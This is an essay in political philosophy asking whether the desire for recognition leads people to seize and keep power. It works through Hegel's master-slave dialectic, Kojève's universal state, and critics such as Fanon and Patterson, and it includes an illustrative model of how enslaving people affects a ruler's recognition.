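# Can the desire for recognition lead people to seize and keep political power?

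## What is the desire for recognition, and what is it supposed to explain?

The desire for recognition is the wish to be acknowledged by others as a person who counts. Philosophers since antiquity have used something like it to explain anger, ambition and revenge, and some have used it to explain why people rule over others. The best-known version comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who in 1807 described two people who risk their lives fighting for each other's recognition until one submits and becomes the other's slave. Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, added that this desire drives history towards a single state over all mankind. If Hegel and Kojève were even partly right, some people seize and keep power out of a desire that neither money nor safety would satisfy.

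The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Recognition*, distinguishes recognising a person from identifying her. A border guard identifies a traveller by matching her face to a passport. He recognises her only if he also takes a positive view of her, for instance as a free agent, and accepts that he owes her a certain treatment. Before modern times, people received honour as members of a group within a fixed hierarchy. This idea of honour later split into equal respect, which everyone can claim, and esteem, which people earn by what they achieve. A person can therefore want others to acknowledge her as an equal, as a superior, or as both at once in different company.

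Suppose an employee writes a report and her manager presents it to the board without naming her. She keeps her salary and her job, but she gets no recognition for her work. A bonus would make up for this only if she took it as an acknowledgement, so recognition differs from wealth. It also differs from status, her rank in the esteem of others, which a psychologist could measure by asking her colleagues to rate her. Colleagues who rate her highly may still talk over her in meetings. Recognition also differs from self-respect, her own view of her worth, which the episode may not affect. Most theorists of recognition doubt that her self-respect could withstand such treatment indefinitely, because they think people depend on the responses of others to value themselves and their projects.

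Theorists' usual political example is the campaign for equal rights. For most of history, societies treated women and people of other races rather like children who could not responsibly shape common rules. A single vote brings its holder almost no material benefit, but it publicly marks her as a citizen like the rest. Still, the example does not cleanly separate recognition from material interests. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that economic exploitation is a separate wrong from cultural disrespect, that workers suffer first of all from exploitation, and that most real injustices mix the two. Axel Honneth, another theorist of recognition, replies that low pay outrages people because they take it as a slight on their standing or their work. But if every grievance about money is really about recognition, no evidence could ever show that somebody wanted the money.

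Power is also different from recognition. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition, under which an actor has power to the extent that it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The actor doesn't have to be admired, so a blackmailer whose victim never learns his name has power but no recognition. Power becomes domination when the people under it can neither refuse it nor hold the ruler to account.

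Concentration of power occurs when a small group gains control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share, as when a president takes over the courts and the election commission. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement of power or values becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely or is very hard to reverse. Many dictators have concentrated power without locking it in. Stead and Hobbs list some causes of leaders' downfall, including death, the generals and officials they relied on, stronger foreign rivals, and slow changes in what people valued. A constitution that hardly anyone can amend locks in an arrangement but may not concentrate power.

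### Five claims in a chain

The thesis that a desire for recognition leads people to seize and keep political power sounds like one idea. It's really a chain of five claims:

1. People want recognition for its own sake.
2. Some people want others to recognise them as superior.
3. They seek this recognition by ruling.
4. The wish has no limit short of ruling everyone.
5. They want their rule to be permanent.

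Each of these claims could be false even if the others were true. The first is that recognition is a final motive (something people want for its own sake) and not just an instrumental one (something they want for what it brings). A merchant, for example, may guard his good name only because it gets him credit. If everyone wanted recognition only for such benefits, people might still try to look superior, conquer their neighbours and found dynasties, but a ruler who already had all the wealth and safety he wanted would have no further use for recognition.

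Or perhaps people do want recognition for its own sake, but only as equals. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama called the desire to be recognised as an equal isothymia, and the desire to be recognised as superior megalothymia. A persecuted minority might fight for a state of its own purely out of isothymia, so people can seek to rule without wanting to be recognised as superior.

The step from wanting to be superior to wanting to rule looks weaker still. A violinist who wants to be known as the best alive has no obvious reason to want to govern. Among those who do want to govern, a landowner may care a great deal about being the first man in his county but not about his rank in the next one. People seem to care most about the esteem of those they deal with, which would limit how widely they want to rule. Someone could also want the acclaim of all mankind without caring what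 happens after his death. He might even decide that stepping down will earn him more admiration than staying in power.

A chain of claims like this is weaker than it seems. If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, for example, the whole chain would have only about a 33% chance of being true (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). However, the claims after the first need not be true of most people. One person in ten thousand would be enough if that person is unusually likely to end up commanding an army, and it's quite plausible that people who badly want to stand above others try harder than most to reach such positions.

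### How much the thesis claims, and what would support it

People who agree that recognition matters in politics may be making very different claims. The most modest is only that the desire for recognition can motivate people to dominate others. One well-documented case would establish this, provided that the person gave up money or safety to rule and gained little from it except acknowledgement.

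The claim that the desire for recognition often motivates domination is about frequency, so a collection of vain tyrants cannot support it. Vanity may be just as common among people who never seek power. Better evidence would come from measuring the desire in a group of people before anyone knows which of them will seek power, then including those who never do in the analysis. Experiments can also help, since an experimenter can offer people esteem without control, or control without esteem, and see which they choose.

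The boldest version of the claim is that the desire for recognition is the main cause of domination. Its defenders have to show that this desire explains more than rival motives do, the most serious of which is probably fear of other people's power. To show this, they need cases in which the motives favour different choices, such as a ruler who could have gained security by accepting a public humiliation, or tribute by forgoing a title. Such cases are rare, because high office usually brings money, protection and deference together. Rulers' testimony doesn't settle much either, because a king may talk of honour when he invades for silver, or of security when he invades from wounded pride.

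### Plato, Hobbes, Rousseau and Smith

Four older writers supply most of the materials from which later authors built the thesis. None of them held the whole chain.

In Book IV of the *Republic*, Plato uses inner conflict to argue that the soul has three parts. A thirsty man sometimes refuses to drink. The same part of him cannot both want the drink and refuse it, so appetite and reason must be distinct. Plato then argues that thymos, the spirited part, with which people feel anger, is distinct from both. He tells of Leontius, who passed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look, was disgusted with himself for wanting to, and finally ran up to them, cursing his own eyes. His anger opposed his appetite, so spirit is not appetite. It is not reason either, since small children are full of rage long before they can reason. On Plato's account, the belief that one has suffered a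 wrong rouses spirit. A noble man who thinks he is in the wrong will not get angry even if the person he injured makes him suffer hunger and cold.

Fukuyama locates the desire for recognition in this spirited part. Benson, in *Francis Fukuyama & the Perils of Identity*, objects that Plato's model of a spirited man is Socrates, who accepted a death sentence from his fellow citizens without craving their approval. The objection has more force against Book IV, where spirit is mostly anger at injustice, than against Book VIII, where, as LibreTexts' *The Spirited Part of the Soul* explains, the person ruled by spirit desires honour, the esteem of other people, above everything else. Even so, Plato's account fits poorly with the later claims in the chain. He describes appetite, which loves wealth, as the insatiable part of the soul and expects it to try to enslave the other parts. Spirit helps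 reason to stop this, unless education has spoiled it.

Hobbes comes much closer to politics in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 13 he describes people with no common power over them and finds three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. He argues that people are roughly equal in ability, so they are equally hopeful of getting what they want, and when two want the same thing they become enemies. Each then has reason to distrust the other, and the most reasonable protection is to strike early and master as many people as possible. Glory causes quarrels because every man expects his companions to value him as highly as he values himself. When they don't, he tries to make them value him more by harming them, and the example is meant to make onlookers value him more too.

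Hobbes links each of these causes to a different use of violence. Competition leads men to make themselves masters of other men's persons, families and cattle, and distrust leads them to defend what they have. Men who seek glory fight over "trifles, as a word, a smile, a different opinion", which sounds more like a motive for duels than for conquest. Elsewhere in the chapter, though, he mentions some who enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest and who pursue it further than their security requires. A few such men could set off a general struggle, because people who would gladly have stayed within modest bounds must then expand too in order to survive. But those few may not want recognition, since a man can enjoy contemplating his own power with nobody watching.

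Rousseau, in *Discourse on the Origin and Foundations of Inequality among Men* (1755), denied that the desire for recognition belongs to human nature. He distinguishes love of oneself, which moves every animal to preserve itself, from amour-propre, a relative feeling that arises only in society and inclines each person to esteem himself above everyone else. He conjectures that amour-propre developed once families lived in neighbouring huts and people gathered around a large tree to sing and dance. They began to look at one another and to want others to look at them, and the best singers, the strongest and the most eloquent became the most highly regarded. Then everyone claimed regard as a right. From then on, people who were injured suffered from the contempt the injury showed as well as the harm, and often found the contempt harder to bear. Rousseau says that before people compared themselves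 with one another, they could rob each other without anyone taking offence.

Rousseau's account gives the wish for superiority a plausible origin and shows how a demand for equal consideration can arise from the same source. But at this stage of his story the result is revenge, not yet government, and the first people of rank are singers and dancers. Also, if society produces amour-propre, some societies might produce more of it than others, and then one can't treat the strength of the motive as constant.

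Adam Smith draws the most direct link between pride and domination in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He believed that slaves' work, though it seems to cost only their keep, is the most expensive of all, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. He thought owners preferred it anyway because the "pride of man makes him love to domineer", and because they found it deeply humiliating to have to persuade people beneath them. An owner will therefore generally choose slaves over free workers wherever the law allows it and the crop can bear the cost. Sugar and tobacco could bear that cost but corn could not, and free men did the great majority of the work in the English colonies that mainly grew corn.

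If Smith is right, planters gave up money to command others, and the modest version of the thesis depends on cases like this. But it is doubtful how much they gave up. Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, finds at least six causes in Smith's full account of why slavery lasted, including custom, a failure of sympathy across ranks and slaveholders' political influence. He concludes that slavery generally persists where the love of domineering and prudence reinforce each other. Most of a West Indian planter's capital consisted of the people he had enslaved, so freeing them would have ruined him whether or not he enjoyed commanding them.

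Scholars also disagree about what Smith thought people enjoy in domineering. Daniel Luban and Thomas Lewis read him as saying that people dominate to win esteem or to be seen as powerful. Santori (2025), in *Domination vs. Persuasion*, rejects this reading. He points to Smith's lectures on jurisprudence, where Smith says the pleasure lies in having things done by order instead of having to bargain. He also cites Smith's contrast between the vain man, who needs others to confirm a worth he half doubts, and the proud man, who is already sure of his. Smith attributes the love of domineering to pride. Santori notes that Augustine drew a related distinction in *The City of God*. A man who loves glory tries not to displease those who judge well, which gives him a reason for restraint that a lover of domination lacks.

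Santori's reading fits the lectures well, though perhaps not perfectly. They also mention a desire to have others below one, and Santori himself says that the proud man likes the company of inferiors because they confirm his belief in his superiority, which looks much like a desire for their recognition. The two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside because a master normally gets both obedience and deference. They would differ if his slaves obeyed him perfectly but openly despised him, since a master who wanted only to have his orders carried out would have no reason to complain.

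## How does Hegel get from the desire for recognition to mastery?

The master in Hegel's story fought for acknowledgement, not service, so he would have good reason to complain about slaves who obeyed him perfectly but despised him. Hegel tells the story in paragraphs 178 to 196 of the 808 in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), a book about the forms that consciousness passes through as it tests what it can be certain of. *Hegel and the Master-Servant Dialectic* (Blunden, 2007) reprints the whole passage with a commentary, alongside Hegel's earlier and later versions, whose differences affect the argument.

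### From the first meeting to the fight

Hegel starts from the claim that a self-conscious being exists as such only when another self-conscious being acknowledges it (paragraph 178). He thinks appetite can't give such a being lasting assurance of itself, even though a hungry animal seems sure of itself without being acknowledged. Someone who eats an apple shows that the apple could not resist his desire, but then the apple is gone, and soon he is hungry again. He needs something that can confirm his importance and still be there afterwards. Only another self-conscious being can do this, because only such a being can choose to yield to him.

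When he does meet one, his position gets worse at first. What he is now depends partly on what the other takes him to be, and he sees the other only as a second copy of himself. He can't repair this alone, since the other is as independent as he is, and Hegel says that "action from one side only would be useless". The two could repair it if each treated the other as free and knew that the other was doing the same. Hegel describes this mutual recognition before any fight begins (paragraphs 182 to 184). The fight happens between two beings who need mutual recognition but don't yet know it.

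From paragraph 185, Hegel follows the encounter between two self-consciousnesses as they experience it. Each is certain of himself but not of the other, who looks to him like one more living thing among the objects around him. Each wants to show, by risking his life, that he is more than this and isn't tied to life as an animal is. He also tries to kill the other, whose life he values no more than his own (paragraph 187). Hegel adds that someone who has never risked his life may well be recognized as a person, but not as a truly independent self-consciousness.

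The claim that people must fight to prove they value something above their lives is probably the weakest step in the argument. People can prove this without attacking anyone, as a hunger striker does, or a woman who runs into a burning house for a neighbour's child. *How Would Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, gives the most plausible reason for the fight. At this stage the two figures have only desire and life, with no laws, customs, shared history or common membership by which to settle each other's standing.

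An earlier version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, makes the motive easier to understand. In a manuscript of 1805–06, Hegel imagines a man who attacks another's property, less to get the goods than to remind the owner that the man is a person too and was ignored when the owner took possession. But this quarrel starts from a slight, and a slight presupposes some idea of what people owe one another, which the two figures in the 1807 version don't have.

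If one of them dies, no one is left to acknowledge the courage the survivor has proved (paragraph 188). Both have to survive, and in paragraph 189 one of them learns that his life is as essential to him as his self-consciousness. Hegel (1830) describes the end of the fight more plainly in the *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences*, an outline of his whole system, where one combatant prefers life, gives up his claim to recognition, and recognises the other as his superior. The fight in this later version is also less murderous, since each man endangers the other's life while wanting to stay alive himself.

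In Hegel's story, each of the two figures wants the other to acknowledge him as independent. Neither sets out to own a slave, but one becomes the master when the other gives in out of fear for his life. The story therefore supports the claim that people want recognition for its own sake much more directly than the claim that they seek it by ruling. Hegel also doesn't explain why, if the two began alike, one cares more about his life than the other.

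Hegel did not always need to explain how the desire for recognition leads to mastery. In the *System of Ethical Life*, a manuscript of 1802–03, lordship follows at once when two individuals of unequal power meet. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Hegel's System of Ethical Life* traces the inequality to the market, which Hegel has already introduced by this point, and denies that lordship here comes from an innate drive to dominate. On that account, a man could become a master without caring what his slave thought of him.

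### What the master gets and what the slave learns

The victor, now the master, controls the slave through the slave's attachment to life, which Hegel calls the slave's chain. The slave works on resistant soil and clay so that the master can simply enjoy the product (paragraph 190). The master also gets recognition, since the slave treats the master's purposes as important and his own as unimportant. But neither of them ever treats the master's will as unimportant, so Hegel calls the recognition one-sided and unequal (paragraph 191).

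Hegel concludes that the master hasn't got what he fought for. The master wanted an independent consciousness to confirm his independence, but he has a dependent one (paragraph 192). The slave's recognition seems defective for two separate reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the slave has shown that he is not an autonomous and competent judge. His recognition also seems insincere, and Blunden compares the master to a torturer who realises that his victim has told him only what he wanted to hear.

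Either of these defects can occur without the other. A Roman might respect the judgement of his learned Greek slave but not know whether to believe the man's compliments. He might also have a free neighbour who sincerely admired him but whom he thought a fool.

The slave does better than the master. During the fight he feared for his whole existence, not just for some possession, and he was no longer sure of anything he had taken to be fixed about himself (paragraph 194). In service he sets his own appetites aside every day and makes things that last. To make the jar from which the master drinks his wine, the slave had to hold back his own desires and shape the clay according to an idea. He can now look at an object that came from his own mind (paragraph 195). Hegel insists that the slave needs both the fear and the work, because a worker who has never feared for everything has only a narrow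 skill and a stubbornness that he mistakes for freedom (paragraph 196).

At the end of paragraph 196 the slave is still a slave, and nobody has recognised him. *How Would Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?* concludes that the master and the slave both reach a dead end, because neither has found another free being who can satisfy his desire for recognition.

### How states began, and what justifies them

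The *Encyclopaedia* version is much shorter (paragraphs 430 to 435) and adds a political claim. In a remark to paragraph 433, Hegel writes that social life and political union first appear in the fight for recognition and the submission to a master. In his view, states outwardly began through force, but force isn't the basis of right. For example, a country may owe its borders to a conqueror and still have laws that its citizens have good reason to obey.

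Hegel sketches how mastery could lead to mutual recognition. A master has to keep his slave alive, so the two come to share an interest in having enough to eat. Instead of consuming whatever they find, they begin to acquire, store and shape things to provide for the future. The slave, who works for someone else's purposes, also gets used to obeying something other than his own appetite. Hegel thinks this prepares people for a condition in which each recognises the others as free and knows that they recognise him (paragraph 436). He calls the original use of force a "necessary and legitimate factor" in the passage to that condition. In these paragraphs he offers no evidence that any state began this way, or that people could not have learned self-restraint otherwise. The idea that people need to be subjected to learn it would also suit anyone who wanted to keep them in subjection.

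A note to paragraph 432 explains why citizens don't go on fighting. The struggle in its extreme form belongs to a state of nature, where people live as separate individuals. It doesn't occur in civil society or the state, because people there already have the recognition that the combatants fought for. The law treats each of them as free and as a person, and they get their honour from the post they fill or the trade they follow. The note is less authoritative than the rest, because it comes from the collected works that Hegel's friends published between 1832 and 1845, after his death. *Encyclopedia, 3.ed., Vol.3*, an online edition of Hegel's own last text, leaves such notes out for that reason. Still, the note agrees with what he published himself. *Hegel, Recognition and Rights* points to his *Philosophy of Right*, where the command of law is to be a person and respect others as persons,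 and suggests that "respect" there means much the same as "recognise".

If Hegel is right about this, the desire for recognition might explain how some people first came to rule others without explaining why anyone seeks power in a modern state. But his account doesn't cover everyone. The law recognises each citizen as an equal, which doesn't satisfy someone who wants to be recognised as superior. Hegel knew there were such people. In paragraph 436 he mentions honour and fame that have lost their connection with real recognition, and he calls them worthless and idle, but that doesn't stop people from wanting them. His account also leaves out people whom the law refuses to treat as persons.

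It doesn't apply to relations between states either, since states have no common law above them. In the *System of Ethical Life*, Hegel had written that a people that finds itself unrecognised must win recognition by war or colonies.

### History, social norms or a single mind?

Whether any of this can explain actual rulers depends on what Hegel was describing, and his readers disagree about that.

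Some readers take the fight as history. Kojève treated it as the beginning of human history. Susan Buck-Morss, in *Hegel and Haiti* (2000), connects the passage with the Haitian Revolution, in which slaves overthrew their French masters a few years before the *Phenomenology* appeared. Blunden thinks the two figures stand for whole communities. He argues that no individual was ever self-sufficient in the way Hegel describes, but isolated communities were, and they often fought when they met. He suggests imagining how Moctezuma reacted to the arrival of Cortés. On this reading, "death" usually means that a people loses its independence, and the slave is a conquered people that must work for its conquerors.

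Blunden's version is the most plausible as history, but it gives the desire for recognition a very small role. He says we don't need honour or hubris to explain the fight, because a stranger who threatens our way of life creates enough drama.

Others, such as the American philosopher Robert Brandom, read the passage as an account of social norms. For Brandom, to recognise someone is to treat her as able to take on commitments and hold other people to theirs. A master claims authority without responsibility and leaves the slave with responsibility but no authority. Brandom takes Hegel to be arguing that such authority is defective as authority. A player who may change the rules of chess whenever he likes can't really win, even if he collects the prize every time. Similarly, a tyrant might have defective authority in Brandom's sense and never feel that anything was missing.

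The text also gives some support for reading master and slave as two sides of one mind. In paragraph 189, just before he names them, Hegel says that pure self-consciousness and attachment to life are both essential, and that they appear as two opposed figures because they have not yet come together. On this reading, a person who wants to be wholly independent has to accept that he also wants to stay alive, and no one needs to rule anyone else.

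*How Would Hegel’s Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?* makes a good case against reading the 1807 text historically, because Hegel's argument doesn't presuppose any institution of slavery and history has its place only in the later chapters on spirit and religion. But *Master-Slave Dialectic* insists that the lord and the bondsman are more than imaginary, although they are "shapes" in a dialectic, and that something real was troubling Hegel. His remark on the origin of states shows that by 1830 he was willing to apply the struggle for recognition to politics.

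The *Phenomenology* is probably best read as making an argument about what recognition requires, and the *Encyclopaedia* as adding a short, undefended claim about history. Neither is evidence of how often people seek power for the sake of recognition, but they suggest a testable prediction, that people who want recognition will be dissatisfied with what they get from their slaves.

### Does mastery defeat itself?

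Many readers have drawn a stronger conclusion, that mastery defeats itself. Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. The master wants recognition.
2. Recognition satisfies him only if it comes from people he regards as free.
3. He doesn't regard his slaves as free.
4. He has nobody else to recognise him.
5. So mastery can't give him what he wants.

In *The Black Man and Hegel*, Frantz Fanon (1952), a psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism from Martinique, says that the colonial master scorns his slaves' consciousness and wants work from them, not recognition. He thinks Hegel is wrong about the colonial slave too. Hegel's slave begins to find his freedom by turning away from his master towards the thing he is making, whereas the colonial slave turns towards the master and wants to be like him, which leaves him less independent.

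Mariana Teixeira, in *Master-Slave Dialectics (in the Colonies)*, points out that the order of events also differs, since in Hegel the struggle produces the inequality, while in the colony inequality exists before any struggle. On Fanon's account, the slaves of the French colonies became free because their masters decided to free them. The freed man was then legally a person and still wanted recognition, but he had nobody to fight for it, because white people told him he was no different from them. Here Fanon relies on Hegel's claim that people who have never risked their lives miss the full truth of recognition. Brown (2024), in *Phenomenology of Flesh*, finds that even if Hegel did have Haiti in mind, this doesn't fully answer Fanon's criticisms.

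If Fanon is right about colonial masters, the wish for recognition from slaves did not cause colonial slavery, and profit is the more likely explanation. The self-defeat argument still holds as a conditional. If a master wants his slaves' recognition, he will be disappointed to find it worth little, and masters who never wanted it are not counterexamples. Hegelians have replied along these lines. Hogan argues that Hegel meant the dialectic to illustrate a failure of freedom, not to describe historical slavery, and that Fanon doesn't reject Hegel's conclusions about what people owe each other. Ng (2024), in *Fanon and Hegel on the Recognition of Humanity*, likewise reads Fanon as developing Hegel's ideas, with a basic right to demand human behaviour from others at the centre. This reply saves the argument, but only by giving up on explaining why people enslave others.

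Fanon may also have overstated his case. He mentions the many statues in France and its colonies that show a white figure caressing the hair of a docile black man whose chains have just been broken. The people who put up these statues seem to have wanted gratitude, which is a kind of acknowledgement. Perhaps they wanted other white people to see them receiving it. Villet, in *Hegel and Fanon on the Question of Mutual Recognition*, argues that the white master seeks recognition from the white community he belongs to.

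The sociologist Orlando Patterson makes this point about slaveholders in general in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). He defines slavery as the "permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". "Natally alienated" means that slaves have lost all the claims other people have by birth, to parents, ancestors and a community. According to The New York Review of Books, he coded 66 slaveholding societies from a sample of 186 cultures. He objects to Hegel that a slave society also contains free people who own no slaves. Masters could draw their honour from these people and from one another, so they did not have to rely on their slaves for it. According to First Things' *Un-Peculiar Institution*, Patterson saw nothing hypocritical in the Southern slaveholder's strong sense of honour and freedom, because he thought those who deny honour and freedom to others are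 best placed to enjoy them.

Court records from the American South show how this could work in practice. *Like Master, Like Man* describes lawsuits in which buyers claimed that a slave was physically or morally "defective", much as they would have done over a horse. Witnesses often explained a slave's character by the way his master had treated him. Other white people therefore judged the master by his slave's conduct, although the slave's opinion of him had no weight of its own in such a case.

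Patterson's survey doesn't settle what masters wanted. Slaves brought wealth, and free neighbours may have honoured masters for that wealth rather than for owning slaves. He also defines slavery as involving dishonour, so he would find dishonour wherever he found slaves. But the self-defeat argument fails as long as some free people think more highly of a man because he owns slaves, since he then has someone other than his slaves to recognise him.

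*How Would Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?* replies that the free non-slaveholders are irrelevant, because Hegel's scene contains two figures and no society. This is true of the text, but it means that nobody can apply the result to a real plantation without adding the free neighbours back in. A better reply is that Patterson confirms part of what Hegel said. If masters cared about their standing among free people and not about what their slaves thought of them, then they too treated the regard of the unfree as worth little. This supports Hegel's claim that a man can't get the recognition he wants from the people he enslaves, but not the claim that mastery defeats itself, since slavery may even be an effective way to impress one's peers.

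### When enslaving people costs a ruler recognition

A small calculation shows how these points fit together. The example and its numbers are the author's own illustration. Suppose that a ruler's recognition is the sum, over everyone who judges him, of the regard they show him multiplied by how free they are:

R = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₙrₙ

Regard (r) runs from −10 for open contempt to 10 for the highest admiration. Freedom (f) runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a person could show contempt without suffering for it. The ruler governs a town of 100 free people who each show him a lukewarm regard of 3. Twenty free lords in the surrounding country each show him a regard of 2. If he enslaves someone, that person shows him a regard of 9 out of fear, but their freedom drops to 0.1.

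| Situation | Free townspeople | Enslaved people | Free lords | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enslaved | 100 × 3 = 300 | 0 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 340 |
| 40 townspeople enslaved, lords unimpressed | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 9 × 0.1 = 36 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 256 |
| 40 townspeople enslaved, lords impressed | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 9 × 0.1 = 36 | 20 × 7 = 140 | 356 |
| All townspeople enslaved, lords as impressed as possible | 0 | 100 × 9 × 0.1 = 90 | 20 × 10 = 200 | 290 |
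| Everyone enslaved, lords included | 0 | 120 × 9 × 0.1 = 108 | 0 | 108 |

Each townsman contributes 3 points when free and only 0.9 when enslaved, so the ruler loses 2.1 points for each man he enslaves, or 84 for all forty. If nobody else is impressed, he is worse off, as Hegel would expect. But if the 20 lords admire him for it, as in Patterson's case, he comes out ahead once their regard rises by more than 4.2 points each (84 ÷ 20). He does worst when he has enslaved everyone and has no free audience left, so with these numbers the wish for recognition would give him a reason to stop well short of ruling everybody.

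How much regard a master gains depends heavily on whom he enslaves. Captives from abroad who had never heard of him contributed nothing before, so each adds 0.9. A townsman who openly despised him adds 5.9, because his contribution rises from −5 to 0.9 when fear makes him submit. A ruler who wants freely given regard therefore has a reason to leave his admirers free and enslave his critics. In Fanon's case, a planter who wants sugar may enslave people even when the total falls, because the total doesn't include their work.

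Hegel would probably object to adding up recognition in this way. He thinks regard is defective when it comes from someone whom the master doesn't recognise in return, and that no amount of it makes up for the defect. If he is right, the slaves' regard should count for nothing, and every total that includes it should be lower. The master would then lose more recognition by enslaving free people who already thought well of him, but he would still gain just as much from the lords.

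A more serious problem is that the ruler has to estimate how free people are, and he may get it wrong. If he believed that his slaves' freedom was 0.5 when it was really 0.1, he would credit himself with 180 from them instead of 36. He would then think that enslaving 40 townspeople had raised his total from 340 to 400, even with the lords unimpressed. Hegel could say that this man is deceived about what he has, and he may well be, but he would still go on enslaving people.

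## Why did Kojève think the desire for recognition ends in one state over everyone?

A ruler who believes that his slaves admire him freely has no reason to free them. Alexandre Kojève was more interested in a ruler who sees that admiration from frightened people is worth little. Because this ruler still wants to be admired, he frees his subjects, educates them, and looks abroad for more people who might admire him. Kojève thought that such rulers, helped by philosophers, were gradually bringing about a single state over all mankind.

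Kojève, who was born in Russia in 1902, gave his Paris lectures between 1933 and 1939. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alexandre Kojève* treats the lectures more as a new theory than as a commentary on Hegel. The theory borrows from Marx the idea that people make themselves by working, and from Martin Heidegger the idea that they live knowing they will die. After the war Kojève worked on joining states together, as an official in the French economics ministry who helped design the European Economic Community.

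### Wanting another person's desire

In *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, Kojève (1969) argues that a man absorbed in looking at something forgets himself, and says "I" again only when he wants something, such as food. Animals want food too, so hunger alone doesn't make him human. Kojève holds that a creature becomes like what it desires, so one that wants only natural things remains a natural thing. To become human, it has to desire something that isn't natural, and he thinks only another desire qualifies.

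In Kojève's examples, a lover who wants more than the other person's body wants that person to want him, and soldiers want an enemy's flag, which has no biological use, because other soldiers want it. For Kojève, if I want someone's desire, I want to take the place of the things she values, so that she values me. This is the desire for recognition. It differs from wanting whatever she wants, because then I would simply want that thing. He adds that people show they are human only by risking their lives for recognition.

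In Hegel's story, two figures who need recognition fight because they don't yet know how else to get it. Kojève argues that this need separates people from animals, and he concludes that "human history is the history of desired Desires".

The argument skips steps. Wanting what others want is different from wanting others to value me. An investor may buy a house in a fashionable street because others want to live there, but only to sell it. People can also want things that are neither the natural things around them nor another person's desire. An engineer may want a bridge over a gorge that has none, and a mother may want her children to be happy after her death. Kojève could say that the engineer really wants admiration for her bridge, but he would then need evidence about engineers, which a definition of human desire can't supply. He has a hypothesis about one strong motive, and it doesn't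 rule out others.

### From the first fight to Napoleon

Kojève thought that the first fight for prestige divided people into masters, who fight, and slaves, who work. The masters win recognition only from people they look down on, and they soon run out of things to do because they have no reason to change a world that already feeds them. The slaves have a reason to change it, and their work gives them the means. According to *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, he saw work as an education in two senses, since it makes the world fitter for people and brings the worker closer to his own idea of himself as free and recognised.

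Frost (2023), in *Global Governance and Justice*, traces the later stages of Kojève's history. Christianity gave the slave a new master, God, who valued each person individually. Under capitalism people served capital instead, and their work gave them more and more control over nature. In the French Revolution, people who worked for a living risked their lives for recognition, as only masters had done before. Kojève believed that Napoleon's soldiers fought to make everyone a citizen, and that nobody would discover a better political principle. He expected the wars and revolutions after 1806 only to spread the Revolution's principles to places that still lacked them.

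Kojève called the result the universal and homogeneous state, in which everyone recognises everyone else. It is universal because it includes all mankind, and homogeneous because citizens' rights and duties do not depend on class, race, sex or nationality.

Hegel's text gives this story little support. Kojève found Napoleon in the discussion of evil and forgiveness that closes the *Phenomenology*'s chapter on spirit, but *Notes on A. Kojève's "Hegelian Concepts" and G. Bataille's "Letter to X* points out that Hegel doesn't mention Napoleon there. Frost adds that Hegel's own final state was one state among others, with social ranks and occasional wars. Hegel thought that law ends the struggle for recognition among citizens, but he put no law above states. Kojève thought that a common law could end the struggle among states too.

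In a 1946 review that Frost quotes, Kojève admitted that Hegel's philosophy was not yet true. He called it a project that people could make true by carrying it out, and he described interpreting Hegel as political propaganda. His account of history therefore shows what he hoped his readers would bring about, but it isn't independent evidence that history is heading towards one state.

### The argument of "Tyranny and Wisdom"

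Kojève said more about slaves than about rulers in his lectures. He gave his fullest account of what a ruler wants in "Tyranny and Wisdom", a long review of Leo Strauss's 1948 book *On Tyranny*. Strauss was a German-born political philosopher who had become friends with Kojève before the war. In the book, he interprets the *Hiero*, a dialogue by the Greek writer Xenophon in which Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, tells the poet Simonides how miserable he is.

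Hiero lives among bodyguards and can't trust anyone's affection. He says that services from people who fear him are no honour, a point Hegel made about the master some two thousand years later. Simonides advises him to win his subjects' love by handing out prizes himself, leaving punishments to others, using his mercenaries to protect the citizens, and spending money on the city instead of on his palace.

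Kojève took this advice much further. With the assumptions written out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A statesman's ultimate motive is the desire for recognition.
2. Recognition satisfies him only if it comes from people whom he considers worthy of giving it.
3. People who obey out of fear, or whose position keeps them dependent, can't give him this.
4. So he has a reason to raise his subjects until their recognition counts.
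5. He has no reason to limit in advance how many people may recognise him, so he wants recognition from everyone who could give it.
6. He can get this recognition only from people who belong to his state.
7. So he has a reason to extend his state to everyone.

Kojève concludes that a statesman will be fully satisfied only at the head of a universal and homogeneous state. He uses "tyranny" without moral disapproval to mean rule by a group whose members freely accept its authority but which has to force everyone else to obey. By this definition, a tyrant always has subjects whose recognition he lacks. According to Frost, Kojève expects such a ruler to free slaves, emancipate women, loosen families' hold over children and make his people richer. He might do this without kindness, as a vain pianist might pay for music lessons in his town so that the audience can tell how good he is.

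Alexander the Great is Kojève's main example. Kojève says Alexander wanted an empire with no fixed borders and no ruling nation, and was willing to dissolve Macedonia and Greece in it. He reads the marriages Alexander arranged between his officers and Persian women as an attempt to create a ruling class that belonged to no single people. But Alexander was a pagan master, who still thought that masters and slaves had different natures. St Paul taught that all believers are equal before God, but that they would live as one community only in heaven. Kojève's final state achieves Paul's equality on earth, in a universal empire like Alexander's.

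The example is doubtful as history. In *Alexander the Great and the Unity of Mankind*, Badian (1958) argued that Alexander never planned to unite mankind and that modern scholars had read the idea into him. Marrying Macedonian officers to Persian noblewomen looks like a sensible way to merge two aristocracies. It did nothing for Persian peasants, whose recognition Alexander would have needed if Kojève is right about him.

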